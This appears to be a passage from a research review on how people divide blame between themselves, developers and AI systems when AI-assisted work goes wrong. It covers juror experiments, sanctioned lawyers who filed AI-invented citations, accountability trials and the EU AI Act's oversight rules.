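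Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one. Across individual cases, the figure was 25 percent. Jurors who thought that the AI they used every day had more of a mind were barely more likely to blame it. By contrast, Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which people blamed AI more, and its company less, when they saw its mind as more humanlike.

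How much of the AI's fault moved to the wrong party depends on what the right division would be. Three jurors in the manuscript case all began with the same split, and then revised it differently:

| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Company takes all of the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
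| Victim and user take more than their proportion | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

If the company should absorb the AI's share of fault, fault moved wrongly to the user, the victim or both in 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, the figure is 27 percent. For the user alone, the figures are about 49 and 17 percent. The lower figures are better evidence that jurors changed their view of the people involved, because a proportional increase keeps the balance among them the same.

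However, every juror had to divide the fault a second time without the AI. No comparison group did so with the AI still included, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts unrelated to AI.

Researchers could use the design to study self-extension by asking users to divide responsibility for a real error twice, with and without the AI as an option. Someone who feels that an assistant is part of them may no longer see it as a separate party that can share the blame, so most of the blame they would otherwise have given it should move to themselves. If they see it only as a product, more of that blame should go to the developer.

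### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. A clogged filter had set off the chain of events, and plant managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, but newspapers reported that human error was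 mainly to blame. The official inquiry described wider failings at the plant but also claimed that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to judging their mistakes without considering the badly designed control room and the managers' decisions. The paper studies a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often people blame operators unfairly. It does show that people can blame an operator for reasons unrelated to how close the operator feels to the machine.

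The consultant could have opened the source table with one click, and nothing forced them to send the report unchecked, so they aren't in a moral crumple zone. That would change if the employer demanded more reports a day than anyone could check, or if the assistant hid its sources. Part of the responsibility would then belong to the employer or the developer. A consultant who felt that the assistant was part of them might still accept all of it, which would give the employer less reason to change its deadlines.

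### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers made different comparisons.

| Study | Who judged | The AI's role | What the researchers compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meyer and colleagues | The user | A firm's robot | Failure with success | Users took less responsibility for failure |
| Longin and colleagues | An observer | A driver's warning system | System on with system off | The AI shared responsibility |
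| Nyilasy and colleagues | The user or an observer | A teammate | AI partner with human partner | The human got a larger share |
| Carro and Lagnado | An observer | An agent with varying freedom | User chose the action with AI chose it | Blame followed the choice |

The results of the robot experiments and the loan experiments are compatible, because people could take less responsibility for failures than for successes and also take more responsibility when their partner is an AI than when it is a human. For example, a consultant might accept 70 percent of the credit for a good report drafted by an AI and 56 percent of the blame for a bad one, but only 45 percent of the blame if a colleague had drafted the bad report.

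The cases also differed in who was harmed. A patient who gets no diagnosis suffers the harm personally and has little reason to feel guilty. A bank employee whose team turned away qualified applicants has wronged other people, and may feel that somebody on the team has to answer for it. The consultant's position is more like the bank employee's, because the client paid for the unwanted stock.

Whether the machine belongs to a provider probably matters too. Patients could blame the practice that supplied the robot, but participants in the loan study could use the sliders to assign blame only within the team. Jörling and colleagues found that people accepted a lot of blame for a robot they felt was theirs, the reverse of the pattern among the patients. Someone who pays for an assistant and has customized it for a year may therefore accept more blame than someone whose employer installed it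 last week, even if neither feels it is part of them.

Control is harder to compare across the studies. The patients had almost none, the students could reject any piece of advice, and the loan stories were vague about it. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (2004) found that users' attributions were more self-serving when software agents were more autonomous. Users of an autonomous agent may be making excuses, but they may also be right that they could have done less to prevent its failures.

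The judge, the victim, the machine's role and the user's control all varied between studies, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The loan story would be a good place to start separating these factors. It could also provide both the detectable and the undetectable errors that a decisive test of self-extension needs. In one version, a payslip in the applicant's file would show that the loan was too large. In another, the applicant would have forged the payslip too well for any employee to detect.

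People judged themselves 8.5 points more leniently than they judged Jo. If self-extension only halved that difference, a test with these two versions would need at least 440 people per group to detect the change. Detecting a change in how people respond to control would probably take more.

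## Surveys and cases from everyday use

Most of the experiments on closeness used imaginary assistants or short sessions. Surveys and court records cover people who use AI in their own lives and work. These sources can show how people feel or what goes wrong, but not whether one causes the other.

### How many people feel that AI is part of them

Surveys don't yet give a reliable estimate of how common it is for people to include AI in the self. The closest figures come from He and colleagues, whose scale includes the standard pairs of overlapping circles. On that item, their 195 Chinese students averaged 4.80 out of 7, and a second sample of 513 Chinese employees averaged 4.88. Taken at face value, these averages would mean that including AI in the self is quite common.

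But the share of people who count as experiencing AI as part of themselves depends on the cutoff, and the pictures don't mark where "close to me" becomes "part of me". If the employees' answers were roughly bell-shaped, about 63 percent chose the fifth pair of circles or a closer one, 29 percent chose the sixth or seventh, and 7 percent chose the seventh. Everyone in both samples had used AI before and volunteered for an online questionnaire, so the averages may be higher than in the general population.

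The 467 Americans and Britons in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, who use AI for company, chose less overlap than the Chinese employees did, averaging 3.46. If the circles measured only affection, the Americans and Britons should have scored higher. The comparison is loose because one group rated AI in general and the other rated a particular AI companion, and because people in different countries may use the same scale differently.

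Within the British and American sample, overlap was associated with affection. Of the paper's five groups of people, the one with the most overlap averaged 5.69. About 65 percent of that group called the AI a friend, partner, spouse or sibling, and fewer than 1 percent called it an assistant or collaborator. In the group with the least overlap, 28 percent called it an assistant or collaborator. The consultant, who describes an assistant as part of how they think, would have been very unusual in the high-overlap group. However, the sample included only people who use AI socially, so someone like the consultant might not have qualified.

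Evidence of attachment to AI is much easier to find than evidence of self-extension. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 31 percent considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15 percent said the relationship was more complicated than that.

Dependence on AI is also different from self-extension. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent on AI. They associated dependence with constant use, efficiency and delegation. Existing questionnaires on AI dependence did not identify these people as dependent, so such questionnaires can miss what people mean when they describe their relationship with AI. A scale for self-extension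 could have the same problem.

Interviews come closer to the consultant's way of talking. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) examines people who conduct research interviews with live suggestions from an AI. It describes a tension between interviewers' desire for a "second self", which thinks as they do, and a "second mind", which offers ideas they would not have had. These labels are the paper's own, and they describe what interviewers wanted rather than what they felt. An AI that thought like the interviewer would probably be worse at noticing what the interviewer had overlooked.

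The form of the output may also matter. *AI-Mediated Self* describes research in which people experienced letters from a simulated future self as representations of themselves, but often saw chat-based agents as friends or counselors. This fits the earlier finding that conversation seems to make people distinguish more clearly between themselves and a machine.

### Closeness over five days

The boundary between a user and an AI might be clear on the first day but fade with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and a third had neither.

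People's ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, and personalization made no reliable difference. Repeated use therefore seems to matter more than personalization. But the study had no comparison group that went without the conversations, so part of the rise may have come from answering the same question five times.

After the last session, participants did a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants who had used a personalized chatbot accepted about as many of the impossible suggestions as those who had not. This is weak evidence about self-extension, because the groups also felt about equally close to their chatbots. Testing its effect would have required a group that felt less close after the same five days.

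Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 0.14 points per session, at almost the same rate as ratings of closeness. If people had also begun to check the chatbot's answers less, these ratings could not show whether closeness or perceived competence was responsible.

### Owning less of the result

The evidence on ownership of AI-assisted work is better, partly because some of it comes from experiments. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, researchers gave about 270 professionals writing tasks like those in their own jobs and assigned them to write without AI, develop their own ideas with it, or copy and paste its answers. Copying reduced people's sense of ownership by nearly 20 percent compared with writing without AI, while developing their own ideas with AI made no meaningful difference.

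Copying also made people nearly 10 percent less confident that they could do the task without AI. They remained less confident after a second task that everyone wrote by hand. If the copiers had come to see the AI's abilities as their own, their confidence should have risen. But the experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, and the copiers were following instructions, which may feel different from choosing to delegate.

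People feel more ownership of AI-written text when they put more into the request. In the first experiment of *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, 29 people asked an AI for short stories. Anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute, or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Both methods led to longer prompts and stronger feelings of ownership than an ordinary button did. Everyone used the ordinary button first, though, so practice may explain some of the increase. The ownership scale, like some others, included a question about responsibility.

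In a second experiment, with 30 people, the software suggested ways to expand the prompt. Prompts became longer still, but ownership did not increase further. Length alone may not increase ownership, perhaps because people feel less attached to details the software proposed.

Smith, Rose and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Examining post-purchase consumer responses to product automation* that automation also interferes with people's feeling that a physical product is their own. They drew on customer reviews, a survey, a virtual reality lab and imagined scenarios. Motives such as identifying with the task or with technology could strengthen, weaken or even reverse the effect. A consultant who is proud of writing well might therefore feel that an AI assistant has taken the work away from them, while a colleague who is proud of being good with AI might regard using it as an achievement.

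The reviews are weaker evidence about ownership specifically, because the researchers counted words such as "me" and "myself" along with "my" and "mine". Their count therefore combines the two feelings that Iseki and colleagues found to be distinct.

### When checking creates ownership

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, 64 people described recent work that did or did not feel like their own. The researchers recruited the participants through their own networks, and most used AI heavily, so the answers are more useful for suggesting ideas than for estimating how common these experiences are.

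One respondent had checked the AI's output but still did not feel that the task was theirs: "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Others felt more ownership after the AI made a bad first attempt, because rejecting it helped them work out what they wanted.

These accounts suggest that checking a piece of work can make people feel that it is theirs. A consultant who finds a wrong growth rate in a report, corrects it and rewrites the paragraph may feel ownership of the report because they checked it. A finding that people who feel ownership of their work check it more therefore does not by itself show that ownership makes people careful.

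Another respondent did not understand much of the code AI had written for them and did not feel responsible for it. This could be misassigned responsibility if they chose to use the code and others relied on it. But it came from feeling too distant from the output, and nothing suggests they felt the AI was part of them.

The survey also found that willingness to tell others about AI use depended heavily on local norms and often had little to do with ownership or pride. Hiding AI use limits whom people can blame. A consultant who has hidden the assistant from the client can't blame it for the wrong growth rate without admitting to having used it.

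### Disowning the text but not the assistant

A person can disown a text and still feel that the system that produced it is part of how they think, so none of this shows that people feel AI is separate from them. Feeling that a text is one's own seems to depend on making the decisions and understanding the result. Self-extension may depend more on habit and on having the system always at hand, as Otto has his notebook. Delegating more work could then weaken people's sense that the text is theirs while strengthening their sense that the system is part of them. After a year of one-line requests, the consultant may not feel like the author of any of the reports, yet be unable to imagine working without the assistant.

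Slips of the tongue are an example of the same split. Someone who says the wrong name will insist they didn't mean to, but they still regard their tongue as their own.

Users can also feel that an AI system is theirs without feeling that it is part of them. Some respondents to the everyday-tasks survey felt that they had shaped a general chatbot into *their* AI. In *Me and my Replika*, Siemon, Strohmann and Islam (2026) studied this feeling of ownership in users of the companion app Replika, through 119,831 reviews and two experiments. They found that design features affected this feeling only through what users believed the features let them do. Two people using the same app can therefore differ in whether they feel it is theirs.

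These combinations could affect vigilance. Someone who feels that the assistant is part of them but the report is not theirs may have little suspicion of the figures and little pride at stake if they are wrong. Someone who regards the report as their own work and the assistant as an outsider has both pride and suspicion as reasons to check. A survey that asks only whether AI-assisted work "feels like mine" can't distinguish the first person from someone who doesn't care about the report.

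### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have produced the most detailed public record of people failing to check AI. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, maintains a database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from the legal software company Vaquill AI, uses that database to count US decisions involving a lawyer. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by early October.

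A minority of the entries in the database involve lawyers. In a separate article, Vaquill AI (2026) counted 587 US entries with a lawyer, out of 1,492 in total. Many of the others involve people representing themselves, such as the plaintiff in *Massetti v. Greenspring Capital Management*, a federal case in Florida.

The increase doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful. At the rate of roughly its first nine months, 2026 would end with about 465 decisions involving lawyers. If lawyers used AI for twice as many filings as in 2025 and were just as careless, there would be 414. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases. However, the database undercounts fakes because it leaves out those that no court has dealt with.

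Three rulings from 2025 give a better idea of what went wrong.

| Ruling | How the invented material got in | What the lawyers told the court | What the judges did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming | A lawyer had his firm's own AI platform add cases to a draft | He had relied on the platform; two colleagues named on the filing had not read it | Fined him $3,000 and each colleague $1,000 |
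| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama | A lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft | He had been in a hurry and had not looked them up | Reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California | A lawyer had ChatGPT improve briefs he had drafted himself | He had not expected it to add invented material, and had not read the result before filing | Fined him $10,000 |

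The lawyers attributed their mistakes to haste, misplaced trust and ignorance of what the software could do. They did not say that the AI had felt like part of them, but this is weak evidence that it hadn't, because such a feeling would be a poor excuse and lawyers facing a penalty choose their words carefully. In *Wadsworth*, the judge gave the lawyers credit for being honest and withdrawing the filing, so they had reason to accept fault whatever they privately believed.

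People's actions are more informative than their explanations. The California lawyer's case most resembles self-extension, because he had written the first draft and may have thought he knew what the brief said. If so, he was relying on familiarity with his own text, which also makes writers miss their own typing errors and doesn't require any closeness to ChatGPT. He had also checked the brief for mistakes, though badly, by running it through other AI programs.

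People with no closeness to the software also missed the errors. The two colleagues in *Wadsworth* had trusted another lawyer, not an AI. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers had good reason to look for errors in the brief, but they didn't notice that the quotations were invented until the court raised the matter, so the judges refused to award them any money. Self-extension can't explain why the opponents missed the invented quotations, so it isn't needed to explain how the brief's author missed them.

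### Whether skipping the check was rational

These lapses look like clear failures of vigilance, because looking up a case is quick. Suppose a check takes two minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $10, and exposes an invented case 95 percent of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in specialized legal research tools. Those rates aren't per citation, and newer tools may be better, so suppose only 1 percent of citations are invented. Checking a citation is then worthwhile if filing an invented case would cost more than about $1,050.

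A $10,000 fine is far above that. But if courts caught only one invented case in ten, the expected fine would be $1,000, and a lawyer who thought only about fines would do slightly better by not checking. Checking would be worthwhile if the lawyer also counted the harm to the client and the court. Some lawyers may skip checks because other people bear much of the risk, which again has nothing to do with how close they feel to the software.

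Courts have responded by increasing the penalties. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that a federal court in Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies these cases at Stanford, notes that filings with fake citations continue despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

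Warnings to lawyers tend to describe AI as another person. Langham (2026), writing for a bar association, advises treating every AI-generated document as "a draft from a first-day clerk" and checking every line. This advice could help a lawyer who has stopped noticing where a text came from. It would have helped less in *Wadsworth*, where people failed to check a human colleague's work.

### How judges assigned the fault

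Judges have mostly held the lawyers who signed or submitted the filings responsible. In *Noland*, the court wrote that a brief should contain no citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified". This matches the standard of control and prevention. A lawyer can look up a case before filing the brief, so the lawyer isn't in a moral crumple zone.

The rule also imposes the same duty on a lawyer who regards ChatGPT as part of their own mind as on one who regards it as a search engine. Courts therefore have no reason to ask about self-extension, and their records will probably never show how common it is among the lawyers they punish.

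The fines in *Wadsworth* show that responsibility can be shared. The judge fined the lawyer who used the AI three times as much as each of the two colleagues who had only let their names appear on the filing. A lawyer who felt that the software was part of them might have accepted all the blame and overlooked that the colleagues could also have caught the error.

### Agents that act in the user's name

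A lawyer has to submit a brief before it can do any harm. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both from 2026, can write to people and buy things through the user's own accounts, so a mistake can reach someone else before the user has seen it. If such an agent emailed the growth rate of 13 percent to the client, the message would come from the consultant's address. Wiles argued that people read through an email drafted with ChatGPT because their name is at the bottom, but an agent can add their name and send the email before they have read it.

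Contracts written for chatbots fit this situation badly. OpenAI's general terms of use from December 2024 made users responsible for evaluating output before they used or shared it, and limited the company's liability to $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. OpenAI wrote those terms before it launched Dots, for a service whose answers people would normally read before acting on them. Under such a limit, a user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240. If an agent wrongly ordered $5,000 worth of stock that the seller wouldn't take back, that user would lose at least $4,760.

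The seller may well be entitled to refuse. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if nobody has reviewed their actions. This protects sellers, who usually can't tell whether a person or an agent placed an order.

Organizations have tried to avoid responsibility for their AI's mistakes by describing it as separate from them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The case shows that people can have a financial reason to describe an AI as separate from themselves, but because the argument was a legal defense, it isn't evidence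 of how the airline's staff felt about the chatbot.

For users of personal agents, the greater risk may be accepting too much responsibility. Suppose a hidden software fault makes an agent order ten times the intended quantity. The user may have to pay the seller, although only the developer could have prevented the error. A user who thinks of the agent as a product would probably complain to the developer, but one who feels that it is part of them might treat the order as their own mistake and pay without complaint. They would then be holding the wrong person responsible, even though the contract put the loss on them.

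Records of agent use could also provide better evidence than surveys. A developer can record which of an agent's messages and purchases users review, and how often they reverse one. With users' consent, researchers could compare those records with users' answers about whether the agent feels like "part of me". The comparison would still not show that this feeling makes users review less, because the people who feel closest to their agents may have the agents that made the fewest mistakes.

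## Trials of measures that keep people checking and answerable

If people take more care over work that reflects on them, telling them in advance that they will have to answer for it should make them check more. Researchers have tested this on students and airline pilots, and it has worked only some of the time.

### Being answerable for the right thing

*Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which students with no flying experience monitored a simulated flight with an imperfect automated aid. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance checked the aid's advice more often, missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Being answerable for other things, such as speed, did not have this effect.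 The extra checking did not measurably slow the students down.

What people have to answer for therefore matters. If the consultant's employer counts only how many reports go out each week, the consultant is answerable for speed, and opening the source table only slows the work.

Airline pilots reacted differently from students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that experimenters would monitor them and interview them about their use of the automation. They told the others that the data-collection computer had broken down, and they switched off the monitors and pointed the video camera away. The two groups performed about equally well, but pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and missed fewer events.

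Mosier and colleagues infer that accountability helps professionals only if they have internalized it. This resembles the argument that owning a result makes people careful, but the evidence is weak. The researchers found the pattern after the fact, and pilots who had checked carefully may have been more willing to say they felt accountable. The prospect of an interview may also add little for pilots, who are already responsible for their passengers' lives.

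Accountability did help in another student experiment. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates picked out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only when they were not held accountable.

It is less clear whether accountability works when nobody is watching. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that the researcher was present in earlier experiments and acted as an authority. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview. The two groups played differently but did not differ reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game did not test whether anyone caught an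 error. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects last, which matters for someone who has used the same assistant for a year.

### A notice about responsibility

Employers often remind staff that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested such a reminder on 93 people, most of them students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it failed to recognize. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

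One group read a notice that European data protection law made them responsible for the selection and required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The notice made people more likely to say they had checked because they felt responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 in the control group). But they did not check reliably more than the control group, or choose better applicants.

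This challenges the idea that feeling responsible is enough to make people careful. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the control group may already have felt fairly responsible, because everyone in an experiment expects the researchers to evaluate them. They also cite research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they made a decision, but not when they had to answer only for how it turned out.

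*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a much longer trial that points the other way, a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters. Those who had to answer for their accuracy became more accurate than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and the gap grew. But having to answer for their reasoning made people better at sharing what they knew. The tournament did not involve AI. Forecasters also eventually find out whether they were right, while the consultant may never hear about a wrong figure. An employer who judged the consultant only on results would therefore often reward luck.

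Accountability also has drawbacks. Hall (2015) reviews research linking it to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. A consultant who fears blame might check all 1,000 figures in a report when only the 100 from scanned tables are worth checking.

None of these experiments varied self-extension, but they suggest that people can be careful without it. Skitka's students presumably did not come to feel that the aid was part of them, yet they checked it more when they had to answer for the result. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka found that among 39 students, those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events (r = 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (r = 0.66). The students answered this question after the task, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done. Feeling that an aid is part of oneself might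 make this kind of off-loading harder.

### Whether awareness is enough

A simpler measure is to tell people that the system makes mistakes and that they are likely to miss them. Another group in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment read that errors might occur and that they should check all relevant information. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group (an effect of 0.67 standard deviations). In the second, they spent about twice as long reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot.

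The warned group chose no better than the control group. On average, they picked 4.39 of the five best applicants in both tasks, while the control group picked 4.10 and 4.46 respectively. The tasks were easy, which left little room for improvement. The warned group may also have read less carefully. In the first task they spent 121 seconds on the applicants' overview pages, compared with 234 in the control group, although the paper does not report a reliable difference in time.

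The warning led people to score their decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 in the control group. The higher score partly reflects the extra pages they had opened, rather than false confidence, because two of the four questions asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked.

Skitka tested fuller training on 144 students. Some learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Out of six wrong instructions, the students who learned about automation bias followed 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 among those told they could verify and 3.31 among those told they must. The highest and lowest groups differed by about 0.75 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect. However, the training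 did not help students notice events the aid failed to announce. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference to either kind of error.

It makes sense that awareness would help with wrong instructions more than with missing alerts. People can doubt an instruction they are given, but to catch an event that nobody has announced, they have to keep looking at the gauges. The consultant's wrong growth rate is more like a wrong instruction, because it appears in the report. If the assistant had left out a competitor, the consultant would have had to notice that it was missing.

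Mosier and colleagues cite research in which people who had experienced an automation failure in training were less complacent than people who had only been told that failures happen. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that measures against automation bias, including exposure to failures, have so far had little success. One difficulty is that people sometimes open the information that would reveal an error and still don't notice it. Awareness alone therefore helps somewhat, mainly with errors that are easy to see, but people still miss many of those, and even Skitka's best-trained students followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

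### Making people think before they accept

Interface designers have tried to change what people do instead of what they know. Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before accepting an answer, for example by having them decide first or wait to see it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, summarize research by Buçinca and colleagues in which such features reduced overreliance but often made the system less usable or less pleasant.

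In Ren's experiment, asking students three short questions before their final answer cut their acceptance of ChatGPT's wrong advice by more than a third. Students in both groups had already chosen their own answer, so choosing first evidently did not protect them very well by itself.

Deciding first may have other benefits. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw an automated ranking before looking at the candidates were less satisfied with their decision, and felt less capable, than people who looked at the candidates first. But deciding first can't help much with a fact that people don't know. The consultant would have to open the source table to decide on a growth rate before seeing the assistant's, and would then already be doing the check.

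A 30-second pause for each of 1,000 figures would add more than eight hours to a report, mostly spent on figures that are almost certainly right. If the software paused only at the 100 figures from scanned tables, the delay would be 50 minutes.

Making answers easier to check avoids this drawback. Welzel and Vincent describe experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers more, while clickable sources led them to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. They also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile. Both results fit the rule that a check is worth making when its benefit outweighs the effort. Payment and feedback, which helped Shaw and Nave's participants overrule more wrong answers, may work by increasing that benefit.

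### Showing people what the AI wrote

People may not realize how much of their writing comes from an AI. Welzel and Vincent had 47 people complete two writing tasks about a short story by O. Henry, with or without an AI suggestion. In the task where the AI offered a complete answer, people who saw it shared 12.8 percent of their vocabulary with it, compared with 10.4 percent among people who had not seen it, a difference of 0.90 standard deviations. Yet across both tasks, most of those who said they had used a suggestion said it gave them direction, and far fewer mentioned wording.

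Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with a sidebar in which bars rise as a draft resembles the AI's text more closely. Only four students tried it. One worked to lower the bars, while another looked at them and decided "I could rely more on it". The display seems to make people more aware of the AI's influence, but the study did not count errors, so it can't show whether this awareness improves checking.

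The bars could even mislead, because the consultant could lower them by rewording the sentence with the growth rate while leaving the figure at 13 percent. Zindulka and colleagues found that rewording also makes people forget where an idea came from, so a week later the consultant might be more likely to mistake the assistant's figure for their own. A link from each figure to its source would avoid this, because it would remain after the sentence was reworded.

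In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose going further, with software that shows the user where several AI agents disagree. One agent would act as devil's advocate, and the user would have to settle the disagreement. Xu and colleagues have not tested this, but they describe how to do so. They would measure pupil size and brain activity as well as eye movements, because a gaze that darts around the screen can mean confusion as well as effort. Gutoreva and colleagues recommend prompts to verify, which are also untested in their own framework, and Skitka's result with the word "Verify" is not encouraging.

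A staged argument would help the consultant only if at least one agent read the table correctly. Xu and colleagues warn that closely related models tend to make the same errors, so they ask for agents that differ substantially from one another.

### What a second reviewer adds

The most obvious remedy for a user who feels too close to an assistant is to have somebody else check the report. Suppose 5 percent of the figures are wrong, and the consultant catches 32 percent of the errors, by checking 40 percent of the figures and spotting 80 percent of the errors in them. A reviewer then catches 60 percent of whatever is left:

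errors left = 5% × (1 − 0.32) × (1 − 0.60) = 1.36%

In a report with 1,000 figures, the consultant cuts the errors from 50 to 34, and the reviewer cuts them to about 14. If the reviewer checks 750 figures at $5 each, the review costs $3,750. It removes about 20 errors that would have cost $500 each, so it saves about $10,200.

The result depends on the reviewer being independent of the assistant. Suppose the reviewer checks figures by asking the same assistant whether they match the scanned tables. If the assistant misreads the tables in the same way for 24 of the 34 remaining errors, it will confirm those 24 as correct. The reviewer then catches 60 percent of the other ten, or six, which leaves 28 errors, or 2.8 percent. The review saves $3,000 and is no longer worth its cost.

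Even a reviewer who examines the evidence personally may lose independence by seeing the AI's answer first. In an experiment Dratsch and colleagues report in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. If a second radiologist sees the same wrong suggestion, the two opinions are much less useful than two independent ones.

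People may also check less because they know someone else is checking. If the consultant halved their checking because a reviewer would follow, 42 errors would reach the reviewer. If the reviewer assumed the consultant had been thorough and caught only 30 percent of them, about 29 would reach the client, only about five fewer than if the consultant had worked alone. In the *Wadsworth* case, two lawyers whose names were on the filing had not read it.

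Experiments suggest that this worry is realistic. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. But the co-pilots weren't reviewers in the usual sense, because they watched the same screen at the same time as the pilots and also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. *Redundant systems*, on an experiment with routine error checking, reports that a backup can strengthen or obscure people's accountability, depending on the backup's status. It may therefore help to tell the consultant that the reviewer will record which errors got through, and not to tell the reviewer how carefully the consultant checked.

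### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

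That duty is sensible, but the trials suggest that awareness is one of the weaker protections. A provider could meet the duty with a notice much like the one in Kupfer and colleagues' study, which led participants to open more pages but not to choose better applicants. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification should prevent one person from leaving the work to the other. But both people may start from the same suggested match, so it doesn't fully solve the problem the radiologists had.

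These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers could use the delay to measure which forms of oversight catch errors. The consultant's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so it would still be up to employers and clients to oversee market reports.

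### Whether to bring the AI closer or keep it separate

Designers can also try to change self-extension, the operator's feeling that a robot is part of them. In *Should The Law Punish Robot Tasks Differently?*, Calo reports Victoria Groom's suggestion, based on experiments with robots, that designers should strengthen this feeling where an operator should feel culpable, as on a battlefield, and weaken it where the main danger is distress, as in search and rescue. Calo imagines a soldier who misreads a situation and orders a robot to fire on civilians. If the robot seems partly to blame, punishing the soldier may seem unfair and may deter others less.

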